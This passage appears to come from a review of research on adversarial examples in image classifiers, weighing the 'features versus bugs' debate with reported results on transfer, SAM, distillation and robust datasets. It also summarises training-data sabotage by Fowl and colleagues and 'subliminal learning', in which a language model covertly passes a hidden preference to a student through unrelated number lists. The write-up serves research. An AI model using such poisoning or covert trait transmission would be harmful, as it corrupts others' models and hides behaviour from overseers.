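Nakkiran took ten steps per image and compared his attack with ordinary PGD at the same budgets. He then tried the results on a new ResNet-18 that was not among the ten, counting a success only when that network gave the exact class the attacker had chosen:

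| Attack | Budget | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD | L2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The last column shows that an eleventh network, which played no part in the attack, was almost immune to it. The attack was explicitly designed not to fool the other ten networks, but it could easily have fooled this one. A rate of 0.8% is close to no transfer at all. A network that gets 5% of ordinary photographs wrong, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would pick the attacker's chosen class about 0.6% of the time by chance.

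The attack found bugs that fooled its target network for almost every photograph, so bugs aren't rare. But the L2 budget of 2.5 is five times the original one. Spread evenly over a picture, it shifts each value by 11 or 12 brightness steps. These success rates alone don't establish that bugs are equally easy to find within the smaller budget.

### What a new network learns from bugs

Nakkiran then rebuilt the shifted-label dataset, in which every dog carries the label "frog", once with ordinary PGD and once with his own attack. He trained a new ResNet-18 on each version and scored its answers on untouched photographs against the true labels and against the shifted ones:

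| Perturbations in the training images | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

After training on bugs, the network classified real dogs as frogs, as a person would expect from the training images and their labels. It had learned nothing from the perturbations that helped it identify the true class. So the surprising result of 2019 depends on the attack method. Even when two perturbations are the same size and fool the same network equally well, a new network may learn to recognise real photographs from only one of them.

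Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result, since they had not meant to deny that such bugs exist. They noted that several earlier papers had already proved that vulnerability can arise from overfitting to a finite sample or from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They welcomed his experiments, including one on artificial black and white squares, as a practical demonstration of what theory had predicted.

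The result means that we can't infer the cause of an adversarial example from that example alone, because a successful attack looks the same to a person whether it changed a predictive pattern or exploited an accidental flaw in the model's weights.

Engstrom and colleagues also used Nakkiran's result to support their own view, because the dataset fitted their trend line between transfer and learning. Universal perturbations, which are single patterns that can be added to many images, are an intermediate case. Park and colleagues found that these transferred less often than ordinary perturbations, both to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG16, and also taught a new network less. They then varied the number of images that one perturbation had to work on. A new network reached 74.5% accuracy on untouched photographs with one image per perturbation, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Their method contains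 no true-class term, so the results are independent evidence that transfer and learnability fall together.

### Could the true-class term hide useful patterns?

The 2.5% may have another explanation. Nakkiran meant the true-class term to keep airplane patterns out of the dog photograph, but an attack can also lower that term by strengthening the dog patterns. The shifted-label dataset would then contain pictures labelled "frog" in which dog patterns, even the faint ones, are unusually strong. A new network would learn even more firmly that dog patterns mean "frog". The perturbations might still contain some genuine frog patterns, but the network would fail on real photographs because the extra dog patterns outweighed them.

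Nakkiran's table doesn't rule this out. The high scores on shifted labels, 75.9% and 70.8%, are what one would expect if his attack had strengthened the original class. Ilyas and colleagues got a lower score, 65.5%, when they attacked an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations should add little of the target's faint patterns. But they used a different architecture and a smaller perturbation budget, so the difference doesn't prove that his attack strengthened the original class.

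Choosing target labels at random makes a better test, because pictures of dogs then receive every label about equally often. The dog patterns therefore predict no label, and strengthening them teaches the network no false rule. If the perturbations still contained target-class patterns, only those patterns would predict the labels, and a new network should learn them, as it does with ordinary PGD.

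Crawford and colleagues built this version in 2026, along with a shifted-label one:

| Training data | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Shifted labels | 33.4% | 7.8% |

With random labels, the new network scored 11.3% on real photographs, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. This would be hard to explain if the perturbations contained many useful patterns of the target class. The true-class term may well strengthen the original class too, which may lower the shifted-label score further, but this isn't the main reason that learning fails.

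The 11.3% doesn't prove that the perturbations are entirely clean. Crawford and colleagues themselves warn that some non-robust features may leak into such examples and may be hard to remove completely. An attack without a true-class term would be a cleaner test still. Nakkiran mentions one in passing, which subtracts the direction that pushes the other networks towards the target:

∇L(f, x, t) − average over i of ∇L(f_i, x, t)

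This removes the shared part of the push towards "airplane" without rewarding the attack for making the image more dog-like. He reports that it works well for small budgets, and that he chose the other loss because it was easier to optimise at larger budgets. He gives no learning results for this version.

### Do networks favour the faint patterns?

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues went further than claiming that useful non-robust features exist. They addressed the worry that PGD leaks only a little of the target class into each picture. If that were so, they argued, a network trained on shifted labels should mostly follow the visible animal and so predict the shifted labels. Instead, their network matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels 16.2% of the time.

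Nakkiran's ordinary PGD results narrowly agree with this for L2, at 33.2% against 27.3%. For L-infinity they show the opposite, at 23.7% against 40.4%, with the new network mostly following the visible animal.

The 23.7% accuracy is still evidence of useful patterns. The network trained on bugs had little to learn except the visible animal, and it scored 2.5%. Using ordinary PGD instead raised the score by 21 points. But the broader claim that networks favour faint patterns over visible ones when the two conflict is only sometimes true, and the result appears to depend on the details of the attack and the training.

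It's not obvious which details matter. Nakkiran used a smaller network, fewer PGD steps and larger budgets. Ilyas and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for each dataset by a grid search, which may have favoured settings that suited the faint patterns. The larger budget is puzzling because it lets PGD add more of the target class to each picture, which should have helped. PGD may have added too much. If the training pictures contain frog patterns far stronger than those in any real frog, the network may learn to respond only to strong ones. The patterns in an ordinary frog would then be too faint to affect the network's answer, and it would classify the picture by the visible frog instead. No one in the exchange tested this.

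Even the gap between 43.7% and 16.2% is only weak evidence of whether networks rely more on the visible animal or the faint patterns in ordinary photographs. In those photographs, both indicate the same class, and no attack has strengthened the patterns.

### How many ordinary attacks are bugs?

Nakkiran deliberately searched for adversarial examples that are only bugs. Crawford and colleagues scored adversarial examples one at a time to try to determine whether ordinary PGD also finds such bugs.

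They trained four further copies of the attacked network with the same architecture and the same procedure, but from different random starts, and averaged the four networks' output probabilities. Then they compared this average for the original photograph with the average for its attacked version. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. To put the distance on a meaningful scale, they divided it by the typical distance between two unaltered photographs, one from the original class and one from the class that the attack produced. In symbols,

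score = JS(original, attacked) / typical JS between the two classes

A score near 1 means the attack shifted the four other networks' outputs from dog to airplane about as much as swapping in a photograph of an airplane would. A score near 0 means their outputs barely changed, so the attack probably exploited a quirk of one network. Crawford and colleagues call these low-scoring cases adversarial bugs.

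They attacked a ResNet-50 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and scored only the attacks that changed its answer. On CIFAR-10, the share of bugs depended heavily on the L-infinity budget and somewhat on where one draws the line:

| | Budget 1/255 | Budget 3/255 | Budget 5/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
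| Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Network's accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

About half of the successful attacks scored below 0.05 at the smallest budget, but almost none did at 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers showed a similar decline, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting bugs often takes a smaller change than exploiting features, and that PGD mostly exploits features once the budget is large enough. They suggest that predictive patterns affect the loss more strongly during training, so an attack that follows the gradient of the loss tends to find them.

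The bugs still exist at 8/255, and Nakkiran found one for 98.6% of images at that budget. PGD isn't pushed toward them when there is an easier way to fool the network, so the table shows what PGD finds rather than what the network is vulnerable to.

The original experiment used an L2 budget of 0.5, which comes to a little over 2/255 per value when spread evenly. That falls between the first two columns, where bugs make up roughly a third to a half of successful attacks at the middle threshold. If L2 attacks behave similarly, the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues may have contained many bugs alongside the useful patterns. Their result would still hold, because a quirk of the first network that predicts nothing can't help a new network classify real photographs. The new network's accuracy must have come from the other perturbations, or from the useful part of mixed ones.

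I would expect the share at 1/255 to be somewhat too high, for a reason that has nothing to do with quirks.

Some photographs lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a slight change in a genuine pattern can change the attacked network's classification. The four other networks would also respond to that change, but only slightly, so the attack would count as a bug. At 1/255 the attack succeeds mainly on such borderline photographs. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one threshold.

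Quirks evidently make up a larger share of the successful attacks on adversarially trained networks, where faint patterns are harder to exploit. At 8/255, 26.1% of successful attacks on such a network scored below 0.05, compared with 0.1% for the network with standard training. Far fewer attacks succeeded, since the adversarially trained network still classified 61.6% of the attacked images correctly. On house numbers, the share scoring below 0.05 was only 3.9%, so it varies a good deal between datasets.

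### Bugs break easily

A useful feature should survive small, common changes to a photograph. A flipped or cropped picture of a bird still shows a bird, and networks are trained on many images altered in such ways. Crawford and colleagues therefore took images they had already attacked, this time with a budget of 16/255, and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training.

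The alterations hardly affected ordinary PGD examples, 95.1% of which still produced the target class. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, 98.1% fooled the network before the alterations and only 3.9% did afterwards. The network returned to the true class for 85.7% of these examples, compared with 4.5% of the ordinary PGD examples.

The fall from 98.1% to 3.9% is strong evidence that the two attacks work differently. The 85.7% is slightly weaker evidence, because the true-class term may have added extra patterns of the original class, which would help the network return to the right answer once the quirk stopped working. Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around a few examples and found that bugs sit in narrow, steep dips, while feature-based examples, much like ordinary photographs, sit in broader ones. This would explain why a small crop or rotation can stop a bug from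 working.

### What transfer can and cannot identify

Nakkiran's attack and the 2026 score both rely on the assumption that a response shared by other networks is a sign of a feature in the data. That assumption can fail in two ways.

A network may use a real pattern that other networks miss. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) illustrates this with two models that learn from separate sets of input features. An attack on one would not fool the other, even if both sets predict the label well. The paper also describes two models that had access to the same inputs but were vulnerable to different perturbations, so fooling both required combining the perturbations. Failure to transfer is therefore not enough to prove that an adversarial example is a bug. Nakkiran's case is stronger because he also showed that a new network couldn't learn from his perturbations, and the 11.3%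 result with random labels strengthens it further. If those perturbations contain rare but useful patterns, a network trained on little else failed to find them.

The opposite mistake is to count a shared quirk as a feature of the data. All the networks in Nakkiran's ensemble were ResNet-18s, and Crawford and colleagues likewise compared each network only with copies of itself. Networks of one design may share oddities that come from the design. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured how much this could matter. They attacked ImageNet classifiers with PGD at 8/255 and took the logarithm of the percentage of attacks that transferred between each pair. Converted back into approximate percentages, their averages are:

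| Networks compared | Average score | Approximate transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s with different random starts | 4.23 | 69% |
| ResNet-50s with different training methods | 3.27 | 26% |
| 69 different architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

An attack that fools most ResNet-50s may thus fool few networks of other designs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) similarly reports that attacks transferred poorly between networks trained on labels and those trained on other tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features that were useful within one kind of training were also of little use in another.

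The shared responses may be quirks of ResNets, or ResNets may be good at finding certain real patterns that other designs overlook. A score based on four identical ResNets can't distinguish the two cases, so some of the 99.9% of attacks at 8/255 that don't count as bugs may not use features of the data. Crawford and colleagues checked the score against learning only at the far end of the scale, with perturbations designed not to transfer at all. An ensemble of several architectures would be a stricter test. Training new networks separately on high-scoring and middling examples would show whether the score tracks useful information in between.

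The distinction has still had a practical use. In *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors*, Cann, Colbert and Amer (2022) wanted a network that cleans an attacked image before passing it to any of several classifiers. A network trained against attacks on one classifier might learn to guard against quirks specific to that classifier, which would not help the others. So they reversed Nakkiran's idea and looked for perturbations that raise the average loss of a group of classifiers.

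### Removing the bugs

If bugs and features are separate weaknesses, some change to training might remove one and leave the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, may be such a change. Adversarial training fits a network to the worst small change in the image. SAM leaves the image alone and fits the network to the worst small change in its own weights:

minimise over θ the average of the largest L(θ + v, x, y) that any small change v can produce

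Sharpness-aware minimization was invented to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it also gives some protection against attacks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) compared it with standard training in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, using AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, at an L2 budget of about 0.13. With it, accuracy rose from 3.4% to 25.4% under attack and from 76.0% to 78.7% on unaltered images. Adversarial training with L2 attacks reached 57.5% under attack but only 64.2% on unaltered images.

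Zhang and colleagues explained the gain by robust features. They analysed a simple model with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and n non-robust features, each of which leans towards the label by a small amount η. They then worked out W, the weight on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the others:

- standard training: W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)
- adversarial training with budget ε: W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2n(η − ε))
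- SAM with weight changes up to ε: about (1 + ⅔ε²) times the standard value

Both methods shift weight towards the robust feature. If η is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, adversarial training doubles W, while SAM raises it by less than 1%. The two limits aren't directly comparable, since one applies to changes in the image and the other to changes in the weights. Still, the model predicts the direction of SAM's effect and gives little reason to expect a large one.

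Crawford and colleagues proposed that SAM removes bugs instead. It discourages sharp dips in the loss, which is where they had found the bugs. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this:

| Budget | Accuracy under attack, standard | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Share of bugs, standard | Share of bugs, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 32.3% | 8.0% |
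| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The shares are for scores below 0.05. Crawford and colleagues also tested whether the features had become more robust. They measured the smallest perturbation that would fool a network when the attack could follow only the gradients of the other copies, and so had to use patterns the copies shared. The average L2 size was 0.38 with standard training, 0.38 with SAM and 1.61 with adversarial training. On house numbers, the averages were 0.65, 0.59 and 1.03. SAM left the shared patterns as easy to manipulate as before, which counts against Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

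One weakness of this comparison is that Crawford and colleagues trained the other copies with SAM too, and SAM might make networks more alike, including in their quirks. Some attacks that previously affected only one network would then affect all of them and no longer count as bugs. That could lower the measured share of bugs without removing the quirks, although it wouldn't by itself explain why accuracy under attack improved at 1/255.

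The accuracy columns almost directly test the 2019 argument by Engstrom and colleagues that fixing bugs would not solve the problem. At 1/255, where bugs made up about half of the successful attacks, SAM raised accuracy by almost 13 points. At 3/255, it removed most of the bugs but raised accuracy by less than 4 points, because PGD could nearly always fool the network through shared patterns instead. At 5/255 and above, SAM did not improve accuracy.

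## Is the new model just copying the old one?

Nearly every label in the MIT datasets looks wrong to a person but matches the output of the network that PGD attacked. For example, a picture of a dog may be labeled "frog", which is also how the attacked network classifies it. A new network trained on such labels might simply be learning to copy the attacked network's answers. Researchers call this distillation, and they normally use it to pass a large model's abilities on to a smaller one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the MIT result was an unusual case of distillation and did not require adversarial perturbations.

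### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the training set, which gave it 63.1% accuracy on the test photographs. He used this network to label all 50,000 training photographs, then threw out every photograph it had labelled correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these mislabelled photographs classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

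A half-trained network's mistakes aren't random, so a new network can learn something useful from them. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues suggested that a half-trained network might have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new network that gets many green pictures labelled "frog" will learn the same association, which is right often enough to help with real frogs. In the experiment, the new network kept almost four-fifths of the first one's accuracy, even though Wallace had removed every frog labelled "frog".

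Wallace then tried pictures from a different task. He trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 99.1% accuracy, and used it to label pictures of clothes. The labels make no sense to a person (one dress is labelled "8"). A new network trained on the clothes with these labels reached 91.04% accuracy on handwritten digits without seeing any digits in training. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when he rescaled the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits.

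The method doesn't always work. Milli and colleagues, whose work Engstrom and colleagues cited in their reply, could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Digits may be an easy case because a network can tell them apart mostly by their strokes and edges, and images of clothes contain many of both.

Wallace's last example was a toy problem with no real pattern in it. He scattered 32 points at random over a square with sides of length 1, gave each point one of two labels at random, and trained a small network until it got all 32 right. He then moved each point by up to 0.12 in each direction until the network changed its answer, and labelled the moved point with the new answer. A second network trained only on the moved points got 23 of the original 32 right. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time. The second network's boundary between the two classes also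 loosely resembled the first network's.

Wallace concluded that training on mislabelled adversarial examples is a special case of learning from a model's errors, and that the perturbations are unnecessary. They are unnecessary for learning from wrong labels in general, but the MIT datasets depend on them. Without them, a network would learn nothing from the random labels and would learn from the shifted ones to call dogs frogs. Wallace's labels are different because his first network assigned each one based on the unaltered picture, so the label already reflects something in that picture, such as a green background. His experiments therefore show that a network can learn from labels that look absurd without using any hidden pattern. They don't explain how a network could learn the true classes from the MIT datasets without using the perturbations.

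### What could the new network be copying?

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the experiments but questioned the explanation. A student network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, might come to resemble its teacher's. But this hardly makes sense when the two networks have different architectures, because their weights don't correspond. Since the MIT experiment had worked with several architectures, Engstrom and colleagues argued that the new network could only be copying features, which was their own hypothesis. By the same logic, ordinary training on photographs labelled by people would also count as distillation, with the people as the teacher.

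They also repeated their World 1 argument, that a network relying on useless features could not teach a good one.

This second argument is stronger, as the toy example helps to show. Wallace scored his second network on the same 32 points that the first had memorised. On new points with new random labels, both networks would get about half right, because random labels can't be predicted. Ilyas and colleagues scored their networks on photographs that neither network had seen. Copying can pass a memorised accident from one network to another, but that accident can't predict the labels of new photographs, so if the new network copied the old one, it must have copied something useful.

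Much of the disagreement is therefore about words, since "distillation" describes how the new network learned and "features" describes what it learned. On the MIT datasets, both accounts predict that the new network will do well.

A stronger version of the copying account does conflict with the MIT account. In this version, any large enough set of examples whose labels agree with the old network's answers will reproduce the old network, whatever the examples contain. Nakkiran's non-transferable examples are evidence against this. Their labels agreed with the attacked network's answers about as often as those of ordinary PGD examples did, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. A weaker version, in which a new network copies only the parts of the old one's behaviour that are easy for it to learn, is probably true but hard to distinguish from the MIT account.

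A more direct test of copying would compare the two networks' mistakes. Networks that independently learned the same useful patterns should share some mistakes, and a copy should share more. Wallace compared the networks' behaviour only in the toy example.

### The argument from VC dimension

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that the altered images are too few to determine a network. They relied on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the models can label in every possible way.

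A linear classifier with d inputs and a threshold has a VC dimension of d + 1, which is 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 picture. It has d weights and one threshold, so its numerical scores on d + 1 random points are enough to solve for all of them, while class labels alone only narrow down the possible values. A deep network is far more flexible, with a VC dimension larger than its training set. Many different networks can therefore agree on all 50,000 training images and disagree everywhere else. Engstrom and colleagues gave the failed reconstruction by Milli and colleagues as an example.

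This argument would also imply, wrongly, that 50,000 ordinary photographs are too few to teach a deep network to classify new ones, since countless networks fit those photographs and fail on others. In practice, training tends to find networks that generalise, and the same tendency could help a student to imitate a teacher. Wallace's account doesn't require a full reconstruction either, since a network with 43.7% accuracy is a very partial copy of one with 95.3%. Nakkiran's data are better evidence against the strong copying account than the VC dimension is.

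### A proof in which both accounts hold

In 2024, mathematical work on simple networks showed how a perturbation can carry over what the old network learned. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They assumed that the training images, treated as lists of numbers, are nearly at right angles to one another. After long training, the network's answer for a new image z then depends only on the sign of w · z, where

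w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_N y_N x_N

Here x₁ to x_N are the training images, y₁ to y_N are their labels, and the λs are positive weights. So w is a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted.

To push image x_n towards a new label t_n, the attack moves it a distance ε along w, forwards if t_n is +1 and backwards if it is −1. The altered image is x_n + ε t_n w/|w|. A second network trained on the altered images also adds up labels times images. If we ignore its own weights, it learns roughly

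average of t_n (x_n + ε t_n w/|w|) = average of t_n x_n + ε w/|w|

The t_n in front of w disappears because its square is always 1. The average of t_n x_n comes from the visible, mislabelled pictures. With random labels, its positive and negative terms tend to cancel as the dataset grows, while ε w/|w| stays the same size. Given enough pictures, the second network follows w and gives the same answers as the first, except on images that closely resemble a few particular training images, whose wrong labels can still decide the answer.

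Kumano and colleagues also proved a version in which the attack alters random noise instead of photographs. A network trained on the altered noise can classify real images, and it can't have learned to do so from useful content in the original pictures, because the originals were only noise. Labels that are always wrong, the case closest to the shifted-label dataset, were harder to handle. For that case, they had to assume that standard networks already concentrate on non-robust features, which is close to what the MIT experiment was supposed to establish.

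The perturbation budget in these proofs has to shrink as the training set grows, and soon becomes unrealistically small. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed this restriction and the one about right angles. They also used an ordinary one-step gradient attack and started the two networks from independent random weights. For random labels, they proved that the networks agree on an image with high probability if it lies far enough from an approximation of each network's decision boundary and both approximations place it in the same class.

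However, the proof requires very wide networks, in which the number of hidden units grows with the square of the number of input values. The networks still have only one hidden layer, so the proof covers features computed directly from pixel values, but not features such as ears and wheels that a deep network can build from simpler ones.

The two networks start from independent weights, so the second can agree with the first without having similar weights, which supports the reply to Wallace. But the theorem also describes copying, because it concludes that the two networks give the same answers. A faint sum of the training images carries those answers from the first network to the second, so Wallace and the MIT group are both right in this setting.

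The proofs don't require the original labels to follow any real pattern. If someone assigned them at random, as Wallace did with his 32 points, w would record that labelling and the perturbations would pass it on. So the theory explains why learning from perturbations works, but it doesn't show that real photographs contain useful patterns. The evidence for that is still the test accuracies. The theory also doesn't show that the patterns are invisible, and Kumano and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust.

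### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, a kind of copying in which the training data seem unrelated to what the student learns. A teacher language model that prefers some animal writes data such as lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists picks up the same preference. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. The model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of its answers before training, 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher with a hidden preference for cats, and 2.9% after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

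A preference for cats has nothing to do with lists of numbers, so the student can only have got it from the teacher. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that this worked as long as the teacher and student shared a base model, so the effect seemed to depend on their common origin.

Cloud and colleagues also had a version with handwritten digits, which is closer to Wallace's experiment. The teacher has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that its training ignores. A student that learns only to match the spare outputs classifies over half of the test digits correctly, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the student saw only random noise:

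| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |

Their explanation is easiest to follow if the teacher and student take one training step each. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss on a digit with respect to its ten digit scores. Let M be a matrix that records how far the digit scores for that picture and the spare outputs for a noise picture depend on the same weights. When the student adjusts its weights to match the teacher's spare outputs, its digit scores change by about

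−c · M Mᵀ g

where c is a positive number. The student's loss on the digit then changes by about −c |Mᵀg|², which can never be positive. Matching the spare outputs on noise therefore either improves the student's digit recognition or leaves it alone. M appears twice because the teacher and student start with the same weights. With different starting weights, the two factors come from different networks and their product can have either sign. Over many steps, Li and colleagues measured a noisy but persistent push in the right direction when the starting weights matched, and almost none when they didn't.

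This supports the distinction Engstrom and colleagues drew in 2019. Copying that depends on matching weights could not have produced the MIT result, because the new networks often had a different architecture.

Later work makes the distinction less sharp. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) showed that the digit experiment depends on the networks having compatible final layers, which turn internal values into outputs. The starting weights don't need to match closely. Networks that start from entirely different weights would normally differ in their final layers too, so this finding doesn't have to conflict with the 9.52%.

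Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred animal preferences between language models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. When students learned from lists of numbers, the effect was usually much weaker between different models than between copies of one model. Among small models called Pythia, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher came to favour the animal more than any control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median rise was 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, models with a common origin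 had no consistent advantage.

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal was in the data. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently but with the same frequencies, which preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models. A different model can learn this kind of signal because it doesn't need the teacher's weights to learn how often a number occurs.

So the first step in the reply to Wallace looks weaker than it did in 2019. Passing between architectures doesn't prove that something is a useful feature of the world, because an arbitrary preference for bears can pass between them too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students acquired some of a teacher's ability to predict the outputs of a network with random weights, though they needed the teacher's probabilities to acquire a significant amount of it, and none matched the teacher. The results on new photographs are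 still hard to explain as copying, because an arbitrary quirk won't raise accuracy on real cats and dogs from 10% to 43.7%.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong answers

If the information is in the pixels, correct labels don't protect training data from someone who can alter the images. Nakkiran's idea for sabotaging training data relies on this. From the original shifted-label figures, he calculated that perturbations with an L2 size of 0.5 would make a network give the shifted label 43.7% of the time. He expected an attacker could force any other rearrangement of the classes in the same way.

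The attack is also relevant to the copying dispute because the labels now come from people, so the old network can influence the new one only through small changes to the pictures. Fowl and colleagues found that this influence doesn't depend on the new network's architecture. They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 pictures perturbed using a ResNet-18, and all five had between about 6% and 11% accuracy on clean photographs.

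On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it mattered more which category the attack pushed each picture towards. A ResNet-18 trained on clean photographs reached 66.56% accuracy. Training on photographs with untargeted perturbations of 4/255 lowered this to 45.07%, but perturbations that pushed all pictures in a category towards the same other category lowered it to 3.57%. Fowl and colleagues suspected that untargeted attacks push most pictures towards a small number of categories, so the added patterns are less useful for telling categories apart and the network doesn't learn them. On this explanation, when each category has its own added pattern, learning that pattern helps the network tell the categories apart.

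Fowl and colleagues proposed the method mainly as protection, for example for a social media company that wants to publish its users' photographs without letting others train on them. In a test on face recognition, it reduced accuracy on the protected people from 86% to 8%. It is less suited to damaging a model that has other sources of data. When they perturbed only part of a training set, the network did about as well as if the perturbed pictures had been left out.

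## Does the vulnerability come from the data or from the training?

Before Fowl and colleagues altered training images to ruin a network, Ilyas and colleagues had altered them so that standard training alone would produce a network that resists attack. If changing the data is enough to do this, the usual training methods can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability.

### Rebuilding every photograph

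Most of an image classifier's layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's representation. The last layer adds up those numbers with different weights to score each class. It receives no other information about the picture, so Ilyas and colleagues treated these numbers as the features that the network uses. They rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training picture to keep, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network.

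Suppose the picture shows a frog. The procedure starts from a different training picture, chosen at random, such as a truck. It then changes the truck's pixels by gradient descent to reduce the distance

‖g(z) − g(x)‖

where x is the frog, z is the picture under construction, and g gives the adversarially trained network's list of numbers for a picture. After 1,000 steps, z goes into the new dataset with the label "frog". No perturbation budget applies, so z can move as far from the truck as it needs to.

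Starting from a random image is meant to make all other features useless for predicting the label. Some frog images start as pictures of trucks and others as pictures of cats or ships, so whatever remains of the starting picture is unrelated to the label. This works only if matching the chosen features doesn't change the others, which Ilyas and colleagues had to assume because they had no list of the others.

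The result is the robust dataset. A control dataset comes from the same procedure, using the representation of a network that had standard training. The two datasets look very different. The truck turns into something like a frog in the robust dataset but still looks more like a truck in the control, presumably because a small change to a truck is enough to make a standard network's representation of it match the frog's.

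Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on both datasets and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs:

| Training | Unaltered photographs | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on ordinary photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, on the control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
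| Adversarial, on ordinary photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control shows that rebuilding pictures doesn't in itself protect a network. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new networks had different architectures, so the pictures don't simply encode the weights of the network used to rebuild them.

The robust dataset gives only part of the protection that adversarial training does. To find out why, Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained on this dataset and attacked it on three kinds of picture, using the 0.25 budget. Under attack, the network correctly classified 77.33% of the rebuilt pictures it had trained on, 62.49% of new pictures rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% of ordinary test photographs. So it lost about 15 points because the pictures were new, and another 14 because real photographs differ from rebuilt ones.

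### What the authors concluded

Engstrom and colleagues argued only that no single part of standard training, such as the ResNet architecture or stochastic gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network's weights), makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. They based this on the robust dataset, because a ResNet trained on it with stochastic gradient descent became fairly robust.

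They also denied claiming that the data alone cause the vulnerability. Photographs may contain useful but fragile patterns that only some architectures can learn. The same data would then make some networks vulnerable but not others.

This argument is sound, but it refutes only claims about every possible dataset. A critic could still make the weaker claim that standard training favours fragile patterns whenever images contain them. The robust dataset also depends on training methods. Ilyas and colleagues needed an adversarially trained network to decide which features to keep, so the protection originally came from adversarial training and reached the new network through the images.

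### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran built a dataset that contains no fragile patterns but still produces a fragile network. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (every value is +1) or all black (every value is −1), with random noise between −0.1 and +0.1 added to each value. About one label in ten is wrong.

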